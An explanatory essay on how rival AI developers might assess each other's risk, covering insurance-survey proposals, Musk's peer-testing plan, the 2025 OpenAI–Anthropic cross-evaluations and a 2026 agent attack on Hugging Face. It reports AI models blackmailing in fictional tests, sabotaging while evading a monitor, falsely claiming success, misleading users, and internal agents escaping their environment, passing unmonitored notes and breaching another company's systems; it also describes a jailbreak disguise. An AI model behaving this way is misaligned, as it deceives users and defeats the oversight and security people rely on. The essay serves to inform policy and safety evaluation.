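# How competing AI developers assess each other's risk, and why they may overstate or understate it

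## What does it mean to ask AI developers to assess their rivals?

An AI developer here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, that trains the most capable AI models. A cross-report is one developer's assessment of how dangerous another developer's models or practices are. Several proposals would use cross-reports, for instance to set insurance premiums or to decide when a government should step in. These proposals assume that the few companies building these systems understand them better than the officials and insurers who have to judge them.

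Those companies also compete. A harsh cross-report can raise a rival's costs or delay its next product, which gives the reporter a reason for overstatement, or rating the rival's risk higher than it believes the risk to be. Because every developer is also assessed by its rivals, all of them might prefer reciprocal leniency, in which they quietly give each other favorable assessments. Whether cross-reports are worth having depends on how strong these two incentives are and whether anyone can write rules that weaken them.

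### Why put a price on a developer's risk?

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, but that reason stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth $300 billion (an invented figure) would lose everything if its model caused $300 billion of damage, and it would lose no more if the damage were $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no motive to prevent the additional damage. Legal scholars call a firm in this position judgment-proof.

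Insurance is the usual remedy. If the premium reflects the risk, a careless firm pays more every year, long before any disaster. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), the independent researcher Cristian Trout proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophic harms, up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves. He also argues that the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the danger, since a company with a higher estimate would have held back more. A premium makes those companies budget for someone else's estimate of the risk.

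But insurers can go bankrupt too, and some losses are too big for the whole industry to cover. For these, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government promise to pay losses above what a developer can pay. In return, the developer would pay an "indemnity fee", which works like an insurance premium. The United States has run a similar scheme for nuclear power plants. Trout points out that governments carry much of this risk anyway, because nobody would believe a government that vowed not to rescue a critical industry or help the victims of a disaster. Charging for the promise recovers some of the cost and could make the companies more careful.

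If a catastrophe ended civilisation, the government could not pay either, so the scheme would no longer be insurance against that risk. The premium would then work as a tax on danger, which Trout himself offers as another way of describing his scheme.

A premium changes behaviour only if it varies with the risk. The government set nuclear fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so operators who trained their staff or maintained their pumps better did not pay less. Trout thinks the fee could have influenced only how powerful a plant to design. The government could also calculate the fee without judging how dangerous a plant was, whereas a premium that follows actual danger requires someone to estimate it.

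An agency could try to estimate the risks itself, but it would have to inspect well-funded companies that hold most of the evidence about their own models. Trout expects this to be expensive and to leave the agency still knowing less than the companies. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has instead proposed that courts impose extra damages when a developer causes a smaller harm of a kind correlated with catastrophic risk. Trout doubts that juries can estimate such correlations well, and he suspects that developers facing this liability would find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on good safety work. He therefore proposes getting the estimates from the people who have the information, including the companies that will pay the premiums.

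### Trout's programme, step by step

The scheme is a sketch in a short workshop paper, and Trout calls it the AI Disaster Insurance Program. It works like this.

1. Any developer that trains a model above a certain amount of effective compute has to join. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into the training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms have become.
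2. The developer pays a premium for each training run. The amount depends on the run's effective compute.
3. A government agency (Trout suggests the Department of Homeland Security) estimates how bad various disasters would be.
4. A survey supplies the other half of the calculation, how likely each disaster is. A typical question would give an amount of compute, a disaster and a period of time, and ask for the probability. The respondents are independent experts, meaning people with no financial interest in any developer's premium, together with the developers themselves. Insurers and government agencies could answer too, where they have no conflict of interest.
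5. The agency repeats the survey at regular intervals, perhaps yearly, and the scale of premiums stays fixed in between. A developer that skipped the last survey may not train a new frontier model until the next one.

The agency pays respondents for answering, but it cannot simply pay for accuracy because nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that has not happened. Trout instead uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the rule pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. A respondent who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too, provided they have no other stake in the answer. Independent experts meet that condition but developers clearly do not, so the rule may not keep their cross-reports honest.

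Trout still sees advantages in asking developers. A developer can report what its private information implies without revealing it. If its researchers have found that a dangerous ability appears at a smaller scale than outsiders think, they can give a higher risk estimate and keep the method secret, which is better for the company and probably for security. He also expects a survey to cost less than inspections, since the respondents compete to be informative.

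To deter cheating, the scheme would heavily fine developers that collude over their answers and give whistleblowers modest rewards. It would also bar participants from polling the experts themselves just before the official poll, because the payment rule works only when people predict others' answers from what they privately know. Trout is confident in the theory and says the studies available when he wrote agreed with it, but he also says the payment rule needs more empirical testing.

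### Leaving out a developer's own answer

A developer whose premium depends on the survey has a reason to give low estimates. Trout offers two ways to deal with this. The agency could pay developers more for honest answers than they would save by lying. Or it could use each developer's estimate only to set the other developers' premiums.

The exclusion option is the more interesting one, and a small example shows what it does. Suppose the panel has 20 members, 17 independent experts and three developers called A, B and C. Everyone believes that the chance of a certain disaster is 1%, and the agency values the damage at $100 billion. Suppose also that the agency takes a plain average of the 19 answers that are left after it drops the developer's own, and charges the expected loss. (All of these numbers are invented, and the payments for answering are left aside.)

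| What the developers report | A pays | B and C each pay |
|---|---|---|
| All three report 1% | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| A reports 5%, B and C report 1% | $1.00 billion | $1.21 billion |
| All three report 0% | $0.89 billion | $0.89 billion |
| A reports 5%, B and C report 0% | $0.89 billion | $1.16 billion |

A's answer can change the premiums B and C pay, but not its own. If all three developers agree to report zero, each saves about $105 million compared with what it would pay if all reported honestly. But once B and C have reported zero, A keeps its full saving even if it breaks the agreement, and breaking it costs B and C more than $250 million each.

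Trout recognises this and describes the arrangement as a prisoner's dilemma. The developers could all lower their premiums by coordinating, but each does better by pushing up its competitors' premiums. He counts this in the scheme's favour because the temptation helps to break up the cartel, though he is also admitting that the exclusion option replaces a motive to understate risk with a motive to overstate it. The agency would be relying on one kind of dishonesty to offset another, and nothing guarantees that the resulting estimate would be accurate.

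The label also assumes that a developer gains when its rivals pay more. In the example, A pays the same whatever it reports, so it gains from overstatement only if it gains from its rivals' higher costs. A developer that cared only about its own costs would be indifferent, and even a small payment for honesty could then be enough to get an honest report. The strength of the motive to overstate therefore depends on how much a developer profits when a competitor pays more.

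The independent experts limit the effect of developers' misreporting. With 197 of them instead of 17, A's exaggeration would add about $20 million to each rival's premium, rather than $210 million. But if the agency averages the answers, a panel large enough to dilute a developer's lies will also dilute its private information, which was the reason for inviting developers.

Trout's sketch has another gap. His sample question specifies an amount of compute but no company, so two developers with equally large training runs, one careful and one reckless, would pay nearly the same premium. This is close to the fault he finds in the nuclear fees. It also prevents A from targeting one rival, since a high answer would raise the premium for all of them. For the premium to reward care, respondents would have to estimate how likely a model from a particular developer, with its particular precautions,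 is to cause the disaster. Trout does speak of an "individualized" fee, so he may have something like this in mind. Developers would then be grading each other by name, and each could choose which rival to target.

### Three kinds of cross-report

A developer might assess a rival by giving a probability in a survey, by testing the rival's model and reporting the results, or by warning a regulator. People tend to discuss these together, as companies checking each other's safety, but the three differ in what the developer needs to know and in what happens afterwards.

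| Kind of cross-report | Who reports | On what | What the report triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that enters a price | Developers, as a minority on a panel of experts | The chance of a given disaster from a rival's models | A change in the rival's premium, by formula |
| Test result | A competitor's safety team, with access to the model | What the model did in particular tests | Pressure to fix the fault, a public alarm, perhaps legal claims |
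| Warning to a regulator | Any developer that sees or suspects a danger | A specific hazard in a rival's model or conduct | An official's decision to investigate, to intervene or to do nothing |

The probability is the hardest of these to check. If a developer says that a rival's next model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, neither a disaster nor the absence of one would prove the estimate wrong. Yet the probability has the most automatic effect, because a formula uses it to calculate a bill.

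A test result can be much better evidence. If a team reports that a model gave working instructions for making a pathogen, it can hand over the inputs so that somebody with no stake in the result can repeat the test. Reproducible evidence does not depend on trusting the team, although the team still chooses which tests to run and which results to mention. A warning may come with a full demonstration or rest on a rumour from a former employee, and the official who receives it has to tell the difference, despite the same lack of information that made the official want a rival's view in the first place.

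### Musk's proposal

Elon Musk has made the best-known call for AI developers to assess each other. His proposal concerns tests and warnings, not premiums. He made it twice in 2026, and the two versions differ more than the coverage suggests.

In July Musk told *The Economist* that competitors should get a week or two of early access to each new model, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He also wanted the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. The government would act only if a company had flagged a problem and the developer responsible was not working on it. His reason was close to Trout's. He thought officials without deep technical understanding would find it hard to know whether a model should be released. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*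 reports that he wanted Chinese developers to take part, with rivals flagging risks to the governments in both Washington and Beijing. Under this scheme, rivals would test models to find problems they could report to regulators.

The September version relies on publicity and the courts. On 14 September, Musk spoke by video link to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. He said that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies should let their rivals test their models, starting immediately or as soon as possible, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026), which drew partly on CNBC's reporting. Each company already has its own safety tests. Musk proposed running every company's tests on every model, so that no company assesses only its own models.

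Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this would work. Before releasing a model, a developer would open it to competitors through an API, an interface that lets outside software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. The competitors would test whether the model could help to make biological or nuclear weapons, and whether it deceives people or behaves maliciously. If the developer didn't fix a fault they found, they would warn the public. Musk thought the threat of civil or criminal claims would then discourage the developer from ignoring the warning, which assumes that courts would give weight to a competitor's word. He compared this to having someone else proofread a book, since authors stop seeing their own mistakes.

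The comparison to proofreading is fair as far as blind spots go, since different teams look for different things, and Musk claimed only that the odds of finding problems would be far higher. But proofreaders don't usually compete with the writers they check, as rival AI developers do. In the same appearance, Musk said that Anthropic cares more about safety than OpenAI does, and he called an OpenAI security test that used thousands of AI agents somewhat reckless. These are informal cross-reports from the owner of a rival company who has fought OpenAI in court and, in February 2025, made a failed $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit that controls it. He may be right on both counts, but he offered nothing that a third party could repeat, and a listener cannot tell how much of his judgement comes from evidence and how much from the feud.

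Musk said xAI's competitors had not accepted the plan, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They do not show each other unreleased models there, Quiroz-Gutierrez noted, and xAI is not a member.

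OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further. In 2025 they briefly opened their models to each other for safety tests, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* described as rare. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on a more formal arrangement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* for *Business Standard*, summarised the reported terms as a legally binding agreement, API access in both directions and a promise to keep none of the other side's data. Rai described the talks as ongoing, whereas "neared" in the earlier headline suggests that the companies came close and stopped. The agreement would have covered only models already on sale, so testers would have raised any alarm after release, not before it, as Musk wants.

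## What can a developer learn by testing a rival's models?

The best evidence on this question comes from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in June and early July 2025. Each company ran internal safety tests on models the other was already selling, and published the results on 27 August. No premium depended on the results, so the exercise gives some idea of what a rival can find out when little money depends directly on its report.

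### How the tests worked

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

Each company tested the other's models only through the public API, so the tests covered the models themselves and not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add instructions and safety filters. Each company also relaxed some of the filters outside its own models because they would have interfered with the tests. An ordinary customer would therefore have encountered more safeguards than the testers did.

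Anthropic produced much of its evidence by having one AI model talk to another. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

1. The researchers started from 250 short instructions, each describing a situation to explore.
2. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests turned the instructions into scenes. It played the user, and it invented any documents or tools the scene needed.
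3. The model under test responded. About 1,000 conversations ran to 32 turns, 16 from each side, and another 250 ran to 80 turns.
4. Claude Opus 4 then read the conversations and scored them for particular kinds of bad behaviour, such as helping with a crime. It did not see which model it was scoring, except in the rare cases where a model named itself.
5. The researchers read some of the conversations and summaries themselves.

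Hiding the models' names stops the judge from favouring its maker's models by name, but some bias may remain because Claude could still prefer answers written the way Claude writes. Bowman and colleagues also warn that the absolute scores mean nothing, because they depend on which situations the instructions cover. They thought clear gaps between models usually reflected a difference in behaviour.

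### What each company found

Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company to be severely misaligned, meaning none showed a strong tendency to work against the people it serves. On most tests, they rated o3 at least as good as Anthropic's best public models.

The testers were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When the standing instructions encouraged it, these models gave detailed help with bomb recipes, drug synthesis and plans for attacking sporting events, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

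Some of the findings were awkward for Anthropic. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to end up encouraging a simulated user who seemed to be delusional. But o3 scored high for needlessly refusing harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

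Anthropic also used fictional scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity for blackmail. In these scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. The researchers had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so the figures can't be compared with those for any other model.

In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to do an ordinary job while secretly completing a harmful one, and a second model watches for anything suspicious. The Claude models got away with sabotage far more often than OpenAI's did. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to Claude being better at the tasks in general when it ran on Anthropic's test software, so the gap may overstate how much more dangerous Claude is.

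OpenAI (2025) in turn reported fairly favorable results for the Claude models. In a test of whether a model could keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. When users tried over several turns to talk a model out of its standing instructions, the Claude models followed those instructions most reliably, slightly ahead of o3.

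Claude did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. Claude was most vulnerable to a very simple disguise, asking how people did the forbidden thing in the past. It scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. In one case a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away families and disabled people. Claude Opus 4 answered with a list of lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked this a failure.

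When asked factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 answered far more often and made more mistakes. This difference matters to customers but has little bearing on the chance of a disaster.

The tests closest to an insurer's concerns were 13 simulated tasks designed to elicit scheming. In one, the model is given a programming problem that cannot be solved, and the test records whether it reports success. OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model. It found the lowest rates of scheming in o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and much higher rates in o4-mini and in Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

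OpenAI could also read some of Claude's reasoning. It noticed that o3 tended to write openly in its reasoning that it was going to lie, while Claude Opus 4 often misled the user without writing anything of the kind. Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and had to leave out every test that needed it. Two companies with nominally equal access could therefore learn different amounts about each other.

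### How much the tests favoured one side

Each company had built its tests around its own models, and this distorted the comparison in both directions. Anthropic's main test software passed instructions for using tools as plain text, in a format designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of all conversations, often by claiming to use a tool and then not using it. Such errors could make a model look incompetent, or make it look safe, because a model that uses its tools badly cannot do much sabotage.

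OpenAI's tests sometimes gave Claude an advantage. Human testers searching for weaknesses in particular models had written the prompts that pressed a model to abandon its instructions. OpenAI replayed these prompts word for word to the other models, so Claude faced attacks tailored to a competitor. OpenAI had also developed almost all of the scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models.

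Even within one company, a change of method could change the ranking. Anthropic ran a second automated tester 50 times per model, for about half an hour each time. This tester received no list of situations and looked for bad behaviour on its own. The OpenAI models were again somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but this time o3 was no better than the Claude models. An insurer that gave o3 a discount based on the longer conversations would have had to justify ignoring this result.

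Both companies said they were not attempting precise comparisons, and that they were looking at what models might try to do without estimating how likely it was in the real world. Bowman and colleagues recommend treating the blackmail results as "existence proofs", which is probably the right way to read most of the exercise. A dangerous answer is reproducible evidence, but if the rival finds nothing, the model may be safe or the rival may have asked the wrong questions. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test, so they may have behaved well partly because they suspected they were being tested.

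Short tests deserve less weight than long ones. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model can respond properly to an opening question, then give in as the user gradually changes the context. The long conversations of 2025 were meant to catch this.

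The companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. This let each correct the other's errors, but it would also have let them soften their findings. Both published results that reflected badly on their own models, which is some evidence against an agreement to soften the findings, though a regulator reading only the final versions could not rule one out.

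### From a test score to a probability

To set a premium, an insurer needs to estimate the chance of a disaster over a year, and a test score is only one input to that estimate. Suppose a rival finds that a model gives dangerous help in 10% of attempts. Suppose also that 20 capable attackers a year ask for such help, that filters miss 5% of the harmful answers, and that 1% of the attackers who get help cause a catastrophe they could not otherwise have caused. Multiplying these gives 0.001 catastrophes a year, or one every thousand years on average.

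If the test result is still 10%, but there are 100 attackers a year, filters miss half of the harmful answers, and the help has a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.25 a year, or one every four years. If each does $100 billion in damage, the expected loss rises from $100 million a year to $25 billion. (All of these numbers are invented.) An insurer can't tell from the rival's test which of the two cases is closer to the truth.

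A 10% attack success rate can understate the risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is about 65%.

| What an insurer would need | What the 2025 tests provide |
|---|---|
| How many people seriously try to cause mass harm with the model each year, or how often the model has a real chance to cause it alone | No estimate, since the testers invented the situations |
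| How often the model cooperates in those conditions, counting repeated attempts | A rate in situations that the testers chose for their difficulty |
| How often filters and monitoring stop the harm | Little, since the companies had relaxed some of the filters |
| How often the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one | An impression of how detailed the help was |
| How much damage follows | No estimate |
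| Which models customers will use during the year | Results for models on sale in June 2025 |

By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, and Anthropic had tested a newer Claude model that it said was much less willing to help with misuse. A yearly premium would have to cover models that did not exist when the rival ran its tests.

A developer may still fill some of these gaps better than an outsider could. OpenAI can presumably see how often people try to misuse its own models, and Anthropic's customers are probably not very different. But this estimate would come from OpenAI's experience rather than from testing Claude, and the insurer would have to take it on trust.

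### The agreement that the companies discussed in 2026

The 2025 exercise was a one-off. The draft agreement that The Information reported in September 2026 would have contractually required mutual testing of commercial models.

Like Rai, Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as ongoing. Both were retelling a story in The Information, which said the companies had recently come close to a deal, before that summer's security incidents at OpenAI. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave more detail in *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. The Information's story relied on one unnamed person, who said the companies and their lawyers had held the discussions earlier in the year. Neither company's spokesperson commented.

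According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before OpenAI's incidents, which included its AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 24 September, Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal after it reached the contract stage. His source was a podcast, The AI Daily Brief, which said the reasons were unknown. The reasons he suggests are his own guesses about what company lawyers would worry about.

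The talks had probably ended by September. Some newspapers described them in the present tense, but this looks like loose rewriting. Only one anonymous source reported the talks, and the only evidence that they ended is a second-hand remark, so they may have resumed privately.

Later news does not point to developers testing each other's models. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been active for several weeks. Such partnerships need not involve testing each other's models. By November OpenAI had turned to outside organisations for its assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, none of which competes with OpenAI to build frontier models.

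These assessors can get source code, training data and versions of models saved partway through training, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will also see some unreleased models. The draft agreement would not have given Anthropic access to any of these.

### Copying a model through its answers

One reason to keep a rival away from a model is that the rival could train on its answers. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without its developer repeating all the work. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but it becomes a problem when a competitor does it without permission.

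Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Training on the outputs of more powerful systems lets developers improve their models rapidly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The accusation is Anthropic's account of its competitors, so it is a kind of cross-report. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice ends.

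Safety testing produces far less material than that. Anthropic's main set of conversations in 2025 contains 26,000 exchanges (1,000 conversations with 16 replies each, plus 250 with 40). If Anthropic held that many with each of the four OpenAI models, the total would be 104,000, less than 1% of what it says the Chinese developers took. Anyone can buy API access to a commercial model, so a testing agreement limited to those models would give a rival little new opportunity to copy them.

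A tester working with relaxed filters also sees answers that ordinary customers do not. Ehsan points out that a rival with privileged access learns about the model's capabilities, safeguards and weak points. If the model is unreleased, a competitor could start learning from its answers before the developer has earned anything from it. The risk of copying is therefore a much better reason to refuse the early access that Musk wants than to refuse tests of released products.

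The draft agreement's promise not to keep data was presumably meant to deal with some of this, but it would also make a rival's findings harder to check. A tester that deletes the model's answers can still pass its prompts to a third party, but the third party may get different answers or find that the developer has quietly changed the model. To convince a regulator, the tester would need to keep a record, perhaps with a body that neither company controls.

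Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because these take a lot of organising and need expertise with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests would reach more people. If someone else ran the tests, a rival could then contribute them without seeing the answers.

Developers worry about leaks even when the tester is not a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that staff of independent evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. In October 2026, the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A company that wants such precautions against an independent evaluator is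 unlikely to give a direct competitor the same access.

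## What can a developer know about a rival's internal practices?

In the 2025 tests, OpenAI and Anthropic learned how each other's public models answer questions, but much less about how the other company works. The serious accidents of 2026 happened inside companies, under conditions that customers never saw. To judge this kind of risk, a developer has to rely on a rival's publications and former employees, shared contractors, industry meetings and the news.

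### Where the information comes from

Safety reports are the easiest source to get. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, but it decides what to cut from the public versions. It gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026). For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a version of another report that included five passages omitted from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An earlier METR review (2025) also drew on interviews with key employees.

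METR comments on whether the redactions were reasonable, so readers can trust the rest more. But a competitor sees only the public version, as an insurer does.

The published tests may also describe the wrong conditions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in September 2026 that companies' pre-release tests may not represent the settings in which they have actually used a model, as Gioino (2026) reported in *We can't trust them completely*. OpenAI had already measured how much the setting can matter. It found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, according to CyberScoop. An honest rival that tested such a model through ChatGPT might have found almost nothing wrong with it. (The 2025 tests bypassed ChatGPT, so they probably suffered less from this.)

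Contractors see far more than the public does. In February 2026 METR began a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, according to METR's list of its reviews.

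METR has examined the internal practices of four competing developers, but that doesn't mean the developers have examined each other's. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its private evidence could go into the public report. Google could learn about Meta from the public report, like anyone else.

A shared contractor can also spread a mistake. ITPro named the testing firm Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that found such an error in its own tests would have good reason to suspect it at the firm's other clients.

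Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, but they may not learn of each other's accidents this way, because a company can report a software flaw without saying that its own agents exploited it. No public evidence shows that any member learned of the 2026 incidents through the Forum, though members may have talked privately.

Newspapers sometimes report what a company has not announced, but these reports give its rivals no advantage over other readers. The Wall Street Journal, for example, reported that OpenAI took about ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models had attacked it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

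Lawsuits can also give a developer information about a rival, though courts may limit access. Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* reports that in February 2025 a judge refused to let OpenAI see documents Meta had produced in a separate copyright case, because OpenAI had asked for more than it needed.

### What a new employee may bring along

People who change employers can know things about their old employer that no report contains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to work at OpenAI. Law360 reported that in March 2025 a magistrate judge ordered him to testify for six hours in a copyright suit against OpenAI, after the authors suing the company argued that he had been responsible for its training datasets. He left around the end of 2020, so he probably knows little first-hand about how OpenAI tests agents now. A researcher who moved last month would know much more,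 at least until the old employer changed its procedures.

The law limits what that researcher can pass on. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it has economic value because others don't know it. A company can sue a former employee who discloses or uses such a secret. It can also sue the new employer if that employer knew, or should have known, where the information came from.

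Companies usually add confidentiality agreements, which can cover information that does not qualify as a trade secret. California generally refuses to enforce promises not to join a competitor, so people move between developers fairly freely, but they must still keep their old employer's secrets.

Employees who move to a rival can take their general skill and experience with them. For example, an engineer who leaves OpenAI for Google can explain what tends to go wrong when hundreds of agents share a test environment. Telling Google that OpenAI's monitoring misses a particular kind of traffic would be much riskier.

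It's less clear whether a record of safety failures is a trade secret. The record doesn't have economic value just because releasing it would embarrass the company, but the company could argue that it would show competitors which methods to avoid. Developers tend to make broad claims about what counts as a trade secret. For example, when xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, it described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

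This causes a problem for Trout's survey, which lets a developer give a probability without revealing its reasons. The Act covers using a secret as well as disclosing it, so a probability based on a former employer's secrets could be unlawful even if nobody explained it. The former employer would have great difficulty proving this, which favours companies willing to take the risk. A cautious company would keep recent hires away from questions about their former employers, so its answers would not draw on the people who know most.

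The Act protects an individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A former employee with evidence of a crime can therefore go straight to the authorities. Passing the evidence through a new employer would involve a competitor with an interest in the outcome, and the employee might lose the protection. It may not cover someone who thinks a test was reckless but legal.

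### What stays hidden

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so no competitor could have bought or tested it.

Internal use differs from public use even when the model is the same. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the attack. Gioino reported that Anthropic also ran Claude without its usual monitoring and filters in tests that went wrong.

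Outsiders knew little about OpenAI's monitoring until it failed. The company later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Agents also got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A competitor that knew about these weaknesses in June would have had valuable information to report, and possibly a way into OpenAI's network.

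Decisions to go ahead with a test are even harder to see. A list of events can show that a test continued after a warning sign without showing who approved it, what they knew or whether anyone objected. OpenAI asked the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but leaves out the earlier weeks, when managers might have stopped the tests.

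### What people knew about the July attack

The sequence below combines a timeline from OpenAI, programmer Simon Willison's summary *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and press accounts of Hugging Face's investigation.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocks out Artifactory, an internal service that stores software | OpenAI knew about the outage |
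| 8 July | OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory and cancels the agents' credentials; agents use the service to reach the internet again | OpenAI knew about the repair but apparently not the new route out |
| 10 July | An agent pieces together 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed online | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents spend about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, partway through |
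| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public knew about the attack but not whose model was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, and learns that it already has | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents did it | Everyone |

In its 16 July notice, Hugging Face said it didn't know which language model the attacker had used, according to Cyber Daily. Willison notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the effects of the attack. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. For four days, any honest developer asked to identify the culprit, including OpenAI, could have suspected any of its competitors.

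Around 11 June, a month before the attack, a rival could truthfully have said that companies test hacking agents with safeguards off and that test environments can leak. That sensible warning would have applied equally to Anthropic and Meta, so it would have given an insurer no reason to charge OpenAI more than the other two.

The specific evidence was on OpenAI's machines. Its agents had been passing notes to each other for months, as Gioino reported, and its monitoring did not flag what they were doing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he is right, the people who could have foreseen it were the OpenAI staff who knew that environment.

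Even after OpenAI admitted to the attack, a rival that had read every public account would have underestimated how many agents were involved until late August. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, but METR's investigation then showed that roughly 700 had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### Two breaches that took longer to come out

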